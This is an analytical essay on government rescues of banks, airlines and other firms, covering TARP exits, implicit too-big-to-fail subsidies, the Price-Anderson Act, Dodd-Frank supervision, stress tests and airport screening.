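The Trump administration came close to another airline rescue in the spring of 2026. Spirit Airlines, a low-cost carrier, had filed for bankruptcy in 2024 and again in 2025, and the war with Iran had pushed fuel to more than double the price assumed in its plans. The government considered providing $500 million in exchange for warrants on up to 90 percent of the airline, according to China Daily (2026). AirlineGeeks' *Spirit Faces Potential End of the Road* (2026) reported that President Trump also raised the idea of buying Spirit and running it as a state asset.

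The Spirit Airlines deal failed because important creditors refused terms that would have put the government's claim ahead of theirs if the airline failed again. Spirit stopped flying on 2 May, and about 17,000 jobs were at risk (Janjevic, 2026, *Spirit Airlines cancels all flights, begins wind-down*). Bloomberg (2026) reported that other low-cost carriers had also asked for help with fuel costs.

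Australia did rescue an airline in this period. Its government lent money to Regional Express, which had entered administration (a form of insolvency) in 2024, and in January 2025 bought A$50 million of the airline's debt from a private investor. Air T, an American company, later agreed to buy the airline with the help of further public loans. Regional Express serves remote towns that have no other flights, whereas most of Spirit's passengers could switch to another carrier.

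### Pay, jobs and buybacks after the conditions ended

Some banks repaid their rescue money early to escape limits on pay. In February 2009 Congress limited bonuses for the best-paid staff at TARP banks to a third of their total pay. The same law dropped the requirement that banks raise new capital before repaying early. Ten large banks, including Goldman Sachs, got permission to repay that June. Linus Wilson and Yan Wendy Wu found in *Escaping TARP* (2012) that banks whose chief executives had earned more in 2008 were more likely to leave early. Larger and financially stronger banks were also more likely to leave early, and they tend to pay more, so the separate effect of the pay rules is hard to measure.

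The last big banks to leave TARP offer better evidence of how pay limits affected repayment. The Treasury had appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, to set pay at the seven firms that had received the most exceptional help, and in October 2009 he cut their top earners' cash pay by about 90 percent. Bank of America, which was looking for a new chief executive, and Citigroup both arranged repayment that December. TARP's special inspector general later found that regulators had relaxed their own demands for new capital to let large banks leave. If so, the pay limits made the banks slightly weaker, because the money they repaid could no longer absorb losses.

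Limits last longer when the state enforces them as a shareholder. In 2014, almost six years after the rescue, the British state told Royal Bank of Scotland that it would vote against bonuses of twice an employee's salary, so the bank capped them at one times salary. Shareholders at Barclays and HSBC allowed the higher limit. American banks had long been free of their rescue conditions by then.

The airlines' job guarantees ended even more abruptly. On 1 October 2020, the day after the first guarantee expired, American and United began furloughing about 32,000 workers. The two airlines recalled them in December, when Congress provided another $15 billion for passenger airlines. That is about $470,000 per furloughed worker for four months, but this figure overstates the cost of each job saved, since the money also paid staff whom the airlines might have let go later. For comparison, David Autor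 and colleagues (2022) estimated that the Paycheck Protection Program, the main pandemic aid for small firms, cost $170,000 to $257,000 for each job it preserved for a year. The guarantee also allowed airlines to offer voluntary departures, which thousands of experienced staff took, and airlines were short of workers when passengers returned.

The General Motors rescue looks far cheaper per job. The Center for Automotive Research, an industry research group, estimated that a shutdown would have eliminated 1.2 million jobs in 2009, which means the Treasury lost less than $9,000 per job saved. That estimate assumes that nobody would have bought the factories and that rivals would have taken some time to replace the lost production. The gap between the two figures probably reflects these assumptions more than the merits of taking shares or paying wages.

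Payments to shareholders resumed and executive pay rose once the restrictions ended. JPMorgan Chase raised its dividend and announced a $15 billion buyback in March 2011. Southwest Airlines restored its dividend in December 2022 and authorised a $2.5 billion buyback in 2024. Delta paid its chief executive $9.6 million in 2022 and $34.2 million in 2023, the year its pay limit ended. The airline bans may have had little effect even while in force, because most carriers were losing money and would have had little to distribute.

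### The stakes taken since 2025

In August 2025 the US government bought 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Much of the money came from grants that Intel was already due under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law subsidising semiconductor factories. Intel was the largest early deal, but the Pentagon had already announced a 15 percent stake in the rare earths miner MP Materials in July. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the government had taken stakes in 40 companies, in fields such as chips, minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy.

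Intel had lost almost $19 billion in 2024, but it was not about to fail, and private investors were still willing to buy its shares. The government took no seat on its board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Klaassen's description of the new stakes as bids for control is therefore too strong in Intel's case, at least on paper. But the government can influence Intel without many votes, because it buys from the company, regulates its exports and can publicly attack its managers. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

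The best argument for the Intel deal is that the company would otherwise have received the grants without giving up any shares. By the end of 2025 the shares were worth more than one and a half times what the government had paid. But when the government took the shares, it dropped the grants' conditions, including its right to reclaim money and share in unexpected profits. Lincicome (2026), in *Will Anyone Stop America's Creeping Socialism?*, argues that the government's stakes have already begun to misallocate capital, politicise business decisions and invite corruption.

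The legal basis is also weaker than in 2008, when Congress explicitly authorised the Treasury to buy banks' assets and required it to take warrants in return. The 2020 law that created payroll support also allowed the Treasury to take warrants. The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and guarantees but does not mention buying shares. The Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its stakes, and the likely justifications are unconvincing, according to *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026).

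Courts may never settle whether the government can legally demand shares in exchange for aid. AIG's largest private shareholder sued over the government's 79.9 percent stake, and in 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand it. He awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. Two years later an appeals court held that the claim belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to sue. Intel also agreed to its deal, and because it depends on federal contracts, it has little reason to sue the government, which is now a shareholder.

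The checklist suggests that these stakes will be harder to end than those of 2008. Banks wanted to end the Treasury's stakes because they paid it a 5 percent annual dividend and it limited their bonuses. Intel pays the government no dividend and gains a powerful ally. The new stakes have no expiry date, and because the money for Intel came largely from existing grants, Congress never had to vote on the cost. With no obligation to sell, the Treasury has held its profitable claim on Fannie Mae since 2008.

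## Guarantees and the expectation of another rescue

A government can end a rescue by selling the shares it bought in a bank, but when it guarantees a bank's debts it has nothing to sell, and creditors may keep expecting its help long after the guarantee ends. That expectation made borrowing cheaper for the largest banks before 2008 and probably still does, though estimates of the saving vary enormously.

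### Why an implicit guarantee needs no law

An explicit guarantee is a legal promise to pay a firm's creditors if the firm cannot. It covers specified debts, usually up to a limit. The FDIC, for instance, insures bank deposits up to $250,000. An implicit guarantee is only the creditors' belief that the state would step in.

Creditors can come to expect a rescue without any statute, because they only need to predict what officials will want to do in a crisis. If a bank's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion and a rescue would cost taxpayers $50 billion, creditors can reasonably expect a rescue whatever ministers said beforehand. Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, writes that creditors lent to the biggest financial firms at "razor thin" margins before 2008 because they presumed that a failure would do great damage, as Lehman Brothers' failure later did.

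Creditors can expect another rescue even when the law forbids it. In 2010 Congress prohibited rescues of individual failing financial firms, but creditors know that a later Congress could reverse this, and that the TARP law took only two weeks to pass. Official denials have not worked well either. Fannie Mae's bonds carried a statement that the United States did not guarantee them, but investors still accepted interest rates close to the government's own, and the Treasury's rescue in September 2008 proved them right. With banks, officials left open whether they would help, an approach that IMF (2014), a study by the International Monetary Fund, calls "constructive ambiguity". Governments can weaken the expectation of rescue only by making failure less damaging, which is the purpose of the resolution rules for failing banks that they adopted after 2008.

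### What a bank saves in a year

Suppose a bank owes $500 billion in bonds and other uninsured debt. Creditors would charge 5 percent a year if they expected no help, but they accept 4.7 percent because they think a rescue is possible. This saves the bank $1.5 billion a year in interest, even though the government has spent nothing.

CORE Econ's *Too big to fail*, a teaching text, calculates this saving by multiplying three numbers: the chance that the bank gets into distress, the chance that the state then rescues it, and how much a rescue reduces creditors' losses. For example, a bank might have a 1 percent chance of distress in a given year and a 50 percent chance of rescue if that happens. If its creditors would lose 60 percent of their money without a rescue and nothing with one, the saving is 1% × 50% × 60%, or 0.3 percent.

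The formula also shows why the saving is a poor measure of how strongly creditors expect a rescue. If the bank becomes half as likely to fail, the saving halves, even if creditors are just as sure of a rescue as before.

### Four ways to measure the advantage

Nobody can observe what a large bank would pay if creditors expected no rescue, so researchers have to estimate it.

The simplest way to estimate the subsidy is to compare what large and small banks pay on their bonds. The IMF found that the largest US banks paid more than others for most of the decade to 2013, and Goldman Sachs and others used this finding to argue that there was hardly any subsidy. But the largest banks had also borrowed more relative to their capital, and they paid less than banks with similar borrowing.

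GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) shows how much estimates of large banks' funding advantage depend on the model and the year. GAO built 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013 to compare otherwise similar banks with $1 trillion and $10 billion in assets. For 2008, the larger bank paid less to borrow in all 42 models, by 0.17 to 6.3 percentage points. For 2013, it paid more in 30 of them. When GAO assumed that banks were as risky in 2013 as in the crisis, the larger bank again paid less in most models. The advantage may therefore have shrunk partly because banks had become safer, and could return in another panic.

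Credit ratings offer a second method. Agencies have rated banks both on their own and with allowance for government support, and researchers use past bond prices to convert the difference into an interest rate. But ratings change slowly, and the agencies disagree. Moody's stopped assuming government support for American bank holding companies in 2013, so an estimate based on its ratings would have dropped suddenly that year.

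Option models estimate the subsidy from an expected rescue by comparing a bank's shares with insurance against default on its bonds. Shareholders usually lose everything when a bank fails, so the price and volatility of its shares indicate how likely failure is. A researcher can use them to calculate what the insurance should cost if no rescue is expected. If the answer is 1 percent a year and the insurance sells for 0.4 percent, the gap of 0.6 percentage points measures the expected rescue of bondholders. The method understates the subsidy if shareholders also expect help, which some received in 2008.

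The fourth method uses only shares. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, estimates how much lower a return investors demand on shares in the most important banks than on shares in other large banks. Before the crisis, the difference was 1.57 percent a year.

| Advantage of the largest banks, percentage points a year | In the crisis | Later |
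|---|---|---|
| GAO, bonds, United States | 0.17 to 6.3 (2008) | From 1.96 to −0.63 (2013) |
| IMF, option model, United States | About 1 (2009) | About 0.15 (2013) |
| Liberty Street Economics, shares, worldwide | 2.37 (before reform) | 1.37 (after reform) |

Most studies find that the advantage peaked in the crisis and then fell, but their estimates of its size differ. CORE Econ reports 106 estimates from 19 studies, ranging from about zero to 3.5 percentage points. The IMF put the total subsidy in 2011–12 at $15 billion to $70 billion a year for the most important American banks and $90 billion to $300 billion a year for those in the euro area.

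Bednarek and Roling (2021), in *Analysing funding costs advantages using European primary market bond yield spreads*, studied almost 75,000 bonds that banks in 28 European countries issued between 2000 and 2019. Systemically important banks, those whose failure would endanger others, paid more to borrow than other banks before 2012 and less afterwards, the opposite of what successful reform should produce. After allowing for risk, the study found no evidence that these banks had a funding advantage. But the sample includes few of their bonds from before 2008 (only 12 from 2000), so it provides weak evidence about the years in which other researchers see an advantage.

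### Less certainty of rescue, but still a large subsidy

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, come closest to isolating the expectation of a rescue. They modelled six large American banks using the banks' accounts and the prices of their debt, shares and share options. At the same risk of insolvency, the banks paid about 170 percent more for wholesale debt, the kind sold to professional investors, after the crisis than before it. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), markets put the chance that the state would rescue such a bank at about 95 percent before 2008. That implied chance fell to around 90 percent and later to as low as 80 percent, but it still averages about 87 percent.

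These findings are more compatible than they seem. The bank with $500 billion of debt has a 1 percent chance of distress, and its creditors would lose 60 percent without a rescue. When the chance of no rescue is 5 percent, creditors need 0.03 percent a year, or $150 million, to cover their expected losses. At 13 percent they need $390 million, and if they expected no rescue they would need $3 billion. The bank's cost of covering default risk therefore rises by 160 percent, but it keeps over 90 percent of its original saving from the expected rescue.

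The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries, evaluated the reforms between 2019 and 2021. FSB (2021) concluded that they had made banks more resilient and produced net benefits to society, and that risk indicators had improved. The FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), a draft of that study, was more cautious about funding costs. It found that the funding advantage had fallen since 2012 but was at least as high as before the crisis. The draft's best evidence that investors' beliefs have changed is the price of insurance against default. Since 2014, insurance against default by a parent company has become more expensive relative to insurance on its subsidiaries. One would expect this if investors took the new rules seriously, because the rules are meant to impose losses first on the parent's creditors while the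 banks it owns keep operating.

The pandemic was not a clean test of the reforms, because governments were supporting the entire economy at the time. Banks absorbed the shock, and an FSB addendum, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2021), found no general rise in their funding costs. The economist Martin Hellwig, in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, argues that too-big-to-fail is "still with us" and that the FSB took too narrow a view of bank capital. With enough capital, a bank can keep lending after a loss instead of having to sell assets and depress prices for everyone else.

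### Who gained in 2008

Veronesi and Zingales used market prices around the rescue announcement of October 2008 to estimate that investors in the largest banks gained $130 billion. Bondholders of Citigroup and of three former investment banks, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch, gained most. JPMorgan Chase's shareholders lost. Their bank was in less danger, and the rescue probably took away its advantage of having weak rivals.

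The rescue gave the largest gains to bondholders who had lent to the banks closest to failure. This matters for the next crisis because bondholders should charge risky banks more, and they have less reason to if they expect another rescue. The officials who designed the rescue can reply that a bankruptcy would have destroyed value for everyone. Veronesi and Zingales estimated that loss at 22 percent of a bank's total value.

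### Did rescued banks take more risk?

Moral hazard is the extra risk people take when they expect others to bear the losses. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, looked for it by comparing banks that the government approved for TARP money with applicants it rejected. After the rescue, the approved banks made riskier loans and moved into riskier securities. Their capital ratios still improved, because they shifted mostly within categories that regulators treated alike. Under the rules of the time, a bank that replaced a 4 percent loan to a sound company with a 9 percent loan to a shaky one took more risk but usually needed no more capital.

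Share prices did reflect the change. A presentation of *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* reports that the rescued banks' beta rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009, even though they had reduced their borrowing. Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the market. Banks with weaker governance increased their risk most.

The comparison has weaknesses. The government did not choose banks at random, and it was urging those it rescued to lend in a recession, when many borrowers were risky. The 5 percent dividend also gave banks a reason to look for higher returns. *Risky business*, from the Spanish business school Esade, points out that Duchin and Sosyura left out the largest banks, which had the strongest implicit guarantee. The research it describes covers 1980 to 2014 and also concludes that bailouts encouraged the rescued banks to take risks.

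Other results are more favourable to the rescue. Lamont Black and Lieu Hazelwood (2013) used banks' own risk ratings of new business loans and found that risk rose at large TARP banks but fell at small ones. Allen Berger, Raluca Roman and John Sedunov (2020) found that TARP reduced banks' contribution to the risk of a wider collapse, mainly because the new capital absorbed losses. A bank can make riskier loans and still be safer overall if it has enough extra capital.

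Germany provides clearer evidence because the state there withdrew an explicit guarantee. Public authorities guaranteed the country's savings banks until 2001, when the government agreed to end the arrangement after a legal challenge under European competition rules. Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler (2014) found that the savings banks then dropped their riskiest borrowers, cut the average loan by 17 percent and charged the remaining borrowers 0.46 percentage points more. German banks outside the arrangement did not change in this way. The evidence that guarantees encourage risk is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that the 2008 rescue itself made banks more reckless is weaker because the rescue also brought capital and supervision.

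### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, had $209 billion in assets and was not among the thirty or so global banks covered by the strictest new rules. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

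The FDIC at first planned to repay only insured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank in full. Two days later the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would protect every depositor there and at Signature Bank, which failed that weekend. They used a legal exception to the rule that the FDIC must choose the cheapest solution. The exception applies if the Treasury secretary, with the support of two-thirds of each of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards, finds a risk to the whole system. The guarantee covered Silicon Valley Bank's ten largest accounts, which together held $13.3 billion.

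Officials feared that companies would miss payrolls on Monday and that uninsured depositors elsewhere would run. Those fears were reasonable, since other regional banks were already losing deposits. The rescue did not protect shareholders or bondholders, and the FDIC recovered the cost, initially estimated at about $16 billion, through a charge on larger banks. The rescue therefore gave the bank's owners little reason to take more risk, but it gave companies with large deposits less reason to check a bank's health.

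The rescue also blurred the line between explicit and implicit guarantees. The $250,000 limit on deposit insurance is still the law, but customers have seen officials set it aside over a weekend. Days later, a senator asked Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen whether small banks in Oklahoma would get the same treatment, and she said it would depend on a finding of systemic risk. A business with $5 million to deposit could reasonably conclude that a large bank was the safer choice.

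Credit Suisse, a global bank for which regulators had prepared a resolution plan, collapsed the same month. Instead of using the plan, the Swiss authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS and backed the sale with public guarantees. Holders of about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds lost everything, so creditors could not count on a complete rescue. But the decision not to use the plan supports Hellwig's doubts more than the FSB's optimism.

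### Did the 2001 airline rescue make the next one easier?

The clearest link between the two airline rescues is the wording of the laws. The 2020 act reused the 2001 act's pay freeze, with a higher threshold, as well as its power to require continued flights and its cap on severance at twice annual pay. Reusing earlier provisions saves time, as it did when politicians in the 1930s borrowed from wartime laws. In mid-March 2020, the industry's trade association asked for $50 billion for passenger airlines, half in grants and half in loans, and Congress set aside those sums within two weeks.

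However, Congress was also aiding restaurants and hairdressers, which nobody had rescued in 2001. Airline creditors also had little reason to feel protected between the two rescues. The 2001 board refused United a guarantee, and United, US Airways, Delta, Northwest and American all filed for bankruptcy between 2002 and 2011. American's chief executive, Doug Parker, told investors in 2017, "I don't think we're ever going to lose money again." If his rivals felt the same, optimism explains their thin reserves better than hope of a rescue does.

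The first rescue probably affected how quickly the second came and what form it took more than whether it happened. The 2020 rescue was far larger and went to every major carrier, so it gave creditors more reason to expect help than the first had. Since Spirit's failure, they have had less reason to expect it for a small airline.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Governments can also decide before an accident who will pay for it, in what order and up to what amount. Congress did this for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A government-sponsored study that year estimated that the worst reactor accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers together would cover only $60 million, and neither the electricity companies nor the reactor manufacturers wanted to risk the difference.

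| Who pays for a large reactor accident | 1957 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: the site's private insurance | $60 million | $500 million |
| Tier 2: charge on all large reactors | None | Up to about $158 million each, roughly $15 billion in total |
| Federal payment fixed in advance | Up to $500 million | None |
| Legal limit on liability | $560 million | Roughly $16 billion |
| Damage above the limit | No commitment | Congress promises to act |

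The government originally provided the second tier itself, for a yearly fee of $30 per thousand kilowatts of heat output. The operator of a reactor producing 3 million kilowatts paid $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover. That price would have been fair only if such a reactor had a full-scale accident less than once in about 5,500 years. In 1975 Congress began replacing the federal money with a charge on reactor operators, and the replacement was complete in 1982.

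If an accident today caused $3 billion of damage, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million. The other $2.5 billion would be divided among about 95 reactors, or some $26 million each. Because the law limits each reactor's payments to about $25 million a year, the operators would finish paying in the second year. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American commercial reactor, cost insurers about $71 million and never reached the second tier, the operators' payments.

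A much larger accident would exhaust both tiers. Japan's government has estimated compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 9 trillion yen, or around $60 billion. Above the limit, the law provides only that Congress will take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public. This third tier has no budget and no fixed amount, so victims would be relying on a prediction that the government will step in, much as a bank's creditors do.

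The limit on liability is also a subsidy, and estimates of its size differ as widely as those for banks. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the charge in 1988. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate in 2008 was about $600,000. Because accidents are so rare, the estimates depend mostly on assumptions about the worst ones.

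The second tier probably reduces moral hazard, because every operator has a financial stake in the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, although fear of public opinion and stricter regulation was reason enough to do so. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) counts nuclear power among the industries that insurance made possible and suggests a mutual insurer, owned by its members, for frontier AI developers, with state backing for the largest losses. Congress has renewed the Price-Anderson Act several times, most recently in 2024, when it extended the act through 2065.

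## Supervisors and agencies created after a rescue

Governments that rescue an industry often set up one office to hand out the money and later a second to prevent another crisis. The first finishes its work when it settles the last loan, as the Air Transportation Stabilization Board did once its six airlines had repaid their loans or gone bankrupt. A supervisor's work continues indefinitely. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created two months after the attacks of September 2001, reached its 25th anniversary in November 2026.

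Supervision also helps politicians justify a rescue, because a senator who voted to save the banks can tell angry voters that the banks now face stricter rules. Writing those rules takes longer than arranging a rescue, so they often arrive when the aid is nearly over. Goldman Sachs had repaid its TARP money more than a year before President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010.

### The parts of the Dodd-Frank Act

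Before the crisis, American banks of all sizes generally followed the same safety rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2023). The Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to write stricter rules for every bank holding company (a company that owns banks) with more than $50 billion in assets.

Some of the firms at the centre of the panic, including AIG and Lehman Brothers, were not bank holding companies. Congress therefore created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators under the Treasury secretary, which can place any financial firm under the Federal Reserve's stricter rules if its failure might endanger the financial system. The council designated four firms: AIG, Prudential, MetLife and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. MetLife sued and won in 2016, and the Trump administration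 did not pursue an appeal. The council withdrew the other three designations by 2018, in some cases after the firm had shrunk or changed its business. The Federal Reserve had not finished writing rules for any of them. The Biden administration made designation easier in 2023 but did not designate any firms.

The act also requires large banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", which explain how each could go through bankruptcy without a public rescue. In 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. The two agencies can impose higher capital requirements on a bank that does not fix its plan and can eventually make it sell businesses.

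If bankruptcy would still be too dangerous, the Treasury secretary can put the firm into orderly liquidation, with the support of two-thirds of the boards of both the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The FDIC then runs the firm, dismisses the managers responsible and makes shareholders and creditors bear the losses. In the first month, it can borrow up to 10 percent of the value of the firm's assets from the Treasury to keep the firm operating. It must recover the money by selling assets or charging other large firms. Nobody has used this procedure, which is one reason creditors may doubt that it would replace a bailout.

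The last part of the act limits the emergency help the government can give. The Federal Reserve may no longer create a programme to lend to just one failing firm, as it did for AIG. Its emergency programmes now need the Treasury secretary's approval, must be open to at least five firms and must exclude insolvent ones. The FDIC cannot repeat its 2008 guarantee of bank debt without Congress's approval. These limits have changed the form of emergency help more than its scale. In 2020 the Federal Reserve opened a series of broad lending programmes, and in 2023 it opened another for banks whose bonds had lost value.

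### From an imagined recession to a capital requirement

The stress test affects banks most directly because it determines how much capital each must have. The Federal Reserve first ran one in 2009 to find out which banks needed more capital, and made it annual in 2012.

Each year, Federal Reserve staff design a hypothetical severe recession. In the 2025 version, unemployment rose to 10 percent, GDP fell by 7.8 percent, house prices by a third and share prices by half. The banks submit detailed data on their loans and investments, and the staff use models to estimate what each bank would earn and lose over the next nine quarters. *Additional Bank-Specific Results* gives these estimates for Citigroup.

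| Citigroup in the 2025 test | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue minus running costs | 48.1 |
| Money set aside for bad loans | −47.4 |
| Losses on trading and on trading partners' defaults | −8.4 |
| Other losses | −3.6 |
| Result before tax | −11.3 |

Credit cards account for more than half of the bad loans. The model then divides Citigroup's common equity, roughly the money that ordinary shareholders have invested or left in the bank, by its risk-weighted assets. The ratio starts at 13.6 percent, drops to 10.4 percent and recovers to 12.5 percent by the end. The low point comes well before the end because a bank sets money aside for bad loans early in a recession but earns revenue throughout.

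The drop of 3.2 percentage points is the main part of the stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve adds the bank's planned dividends for four quarters, about 0.4 percent of risk-weighted assets for Citigroup, which brings the buffer to 3.6 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) shows the remaining steps.

- Every large bank needs a minimum of 4.5 percent.
- Citigroup's stress capital buffer adds 3.6 percent.
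- A surcharge for banks whose failure would endanger others adds 3.5 percent.

The total requirement is 11.6 percent of risk-weighted assets. Citigroup had $1,140 billion of these assets at the end of 2024, so it needed about $132 billion of capital and had about $155 billion. If a bank falls below its requirement, automatic limits apply to its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

No bank's buffer can be lower than 2.5 percent. Charles Schwab, a broker whose capital ratio rose in the hypothetical recession, still has a buffer of 2.5 percent, while Deutsche Bank's American arm has one of 11.5 percent.

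Common equity at the 22 banks in the 2025 stress test rose from about 5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 13.4 percent in early 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. The stress tests explain only part of the increase, because international rules on bank capital became stricter in the same years. A test can also miss a risk its designers did not imagine. The main scenarios for 2025 and 2026 both assume that interest rates fall, whereas rising rates brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

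### The loosening of 2018 and 2025–26

In 2018 Congress freed banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets from most of the stricter rules. It let the Federal Reserve decide which of those rules to apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve exempted them from several. Many banks in this middle group now take the stress test only every other year. Banks with more than $250 billion, and the eight most important to the global system, remained subject to all the stricter rules.

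Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had asked Congress for the higher threshold in 2015. The bank had grown so quickly that most of the remaining rules did not yet apply to it when it failed in 2023. Signature and First Republic, the two other large banks that failed that spring, had no holding company, so the regime did not apply to them. The original rules would probably have made Silicon Valley Bank keep more assets that it could sell quickly. It is less clear that they would have prevented the run, since the bank's supervisors had already noticed its interest-rate problem and had not forced it to act.

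The failures led regulators to propose in July 2023 that large banks hold about 16 percent more capital. The banks campaigned against the plan, including with television advertisements. Regulators cut the increase to about 9 percent in 2024 and never completed the rule.

Under the second Trump administration, regulators moved towards lighter rules. In November 2025 they reduced an extra leverage requirement, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk. The change lowered required capital by more than $200 billion at the largest groups' banking subsidiaries, but by only about $13 billion for the groups as a whole.

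The projected capital losses in the stress tests also shrank. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test, 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. The Associated Press described the 2025 test as notably less vigorous than earlier ones (Sweet, 2025, *Big banks all pass the Fed's less vigorous stress tests*). The Federal Reserve attributes only 0.2 points of the change from 2024 to 2025 to a milder scenario and 0.4 points to higher projected revenue. The 2026 scenario had a smaller fall in GDP than the 2025 one but larger falls in share and commercial property prices. The Federal Reserve estimated losses of $708 billion at 32 banks, all of which stayed above the minimum capital ratio (Federal Reserve, 2026).

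In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze the banks' buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models. One governor, Michael Barr, voted against the freeze because it kept buffers at outdated levels. He also objected to model changes he thought made the test easier. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) wrote, "Weaker stress tests undermine the stress test's credibility."

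Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 for a chance to comment on its stress test scenarios. On 30 September 2026, its board voted 6 to 1 to invite comments on scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to Bao (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the averaging starts in 2028, and the Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

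Averaging can raise a bank's buffer as well as lower it. Goldman Sachs's capital ratio fell by 2.7 points in the 2025 test, but by an average of 4.1 points over the 2024 and 2025 tests. Adding dividends of about 0.7 points gives a buffer of 3.4 percent on the 2025 result alone and 4.8 percent on the average. The yearly comments are more likely to weaken the test. A bank that knows the models in advance can buy assets whose risk the models underestimate, much as rescued banks took more risk within categories that regulators treated alike. The banks reply that openness makes the models more accurate and lets banks plan their capital properly. Both effects are plausible, and the first test under the new rules had not taken place by December 2026.

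The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the Dodd-Frank Act created to police mortgages, credit cards and other household loans, has faced a more direct attack. In 2025 the administration tried to dismiss most of its staff, and Congress cut the cap on its funding by almost half.

### What the bank rules show about the ratchet and the sine curve

Higgs and Coffee would both expect rules to loosen as a crisis recedes. Under Higgs's ratchet, the loosening stops before the rules return to their pre-crisis level, while under Coffee's sine curve it continues until a new crisis tightens them again.

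| Part of the act | What weakened | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight council | No designated firm since 2018 | The council and its power to designate |
| Stress tests | Fewer banks, smaller losses, frozen buffers | Tests that set a binding requirement |
| Resolution plans | Longer gaps between plans, smaller banks exempt | Plans from the largest banks |
| Orderly liquidation | Nothing, but nobody has used it | The full procedure |
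| Limits on emergency lending | Nothing | The limits |

Sixteen years after the act, the ratchet better describes its bodies and legal powers. In 2017 the House voted to repeal both orderly liquidation and the council's power to designate firms, but the bill never became law. Capital requirements are also well above their level before the crisis. Without the crisis they would probably have fallen, because in 2007 American regulators adopted rules that let the biggest banks use their own models to calculate their required capital.

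Coffee's theory describes how strictly regulators use those powers. The rules that loosened most were those that cost banks money and that few voters could name. But his theory also predicts that rules tighten after a crisis, and they did not after three large banks collapsed in 2023. He could answer that the crisis was too small, since the government protected depositors within days and few voters stayed angry for long. Loosening can also take decades, as it did after 1929, so the bodies that remain could still disappear.

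The limits on emergency lending fit neither theory well. The crisis left the government with less power to rescue a single firm than it had in 2008, and no later Congress has permanently restored that power.

### Airport screening before and after 2001

Congress also created a supervisor alongside the airline rescue of 2001, but it had this one screen passengers itself. Airlines had been responsible for screening since 1973, under Federal Aviation Administration rules, and most hired the cheapest contractor. GAO reported in 2000 that screener turnover averaged 126 percent a year at 19 large airports. Many screeners started at $6 an hour or less.

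After the attacks, the Senate voted 100 to 0 for federal screeners. The House preferred contractors under federal supervision. President Bush signed the compromise on 19 November 2001. It required a federal workforce at nearly every commercial airport within a year, but allowed private screeners at five airports as a trial and let other airports apply to use them after three years. Critics had a strong case that the contractors paid and trained screeners poorly, but a weaker case for blaming them for the attacks, because the rules at the time allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches.

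The TSA hired more than 50,000 screeners in about a year, to replace some 16,000. It now covers more than 430 airports, and its budget exceeds $10 billion a year. Passengers pay part of this through a ticket fee, which Congress raised in 2014 from $2.50 per flight, capped at $5 each way, to $5.60 each way. Congress diverts more than $1 billion a year of the proceeds to reduce the federal deficit. Airlines also paid the TSA a charge based on what they had spent on screening in 2000. Congress abolished that charge in 2014, so airlines no longer bear a cost they had before the attacks.

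### Evidence on the TSA's performance

The known test results are poor. In 2015 undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results leaked to the press. In 1987 contract screeners missed about 20 percent of the dangerous objects that government testers carried. The two figures do not show that screening got worse, since the later testers knew the system's weaknesses and hid their weapons better.

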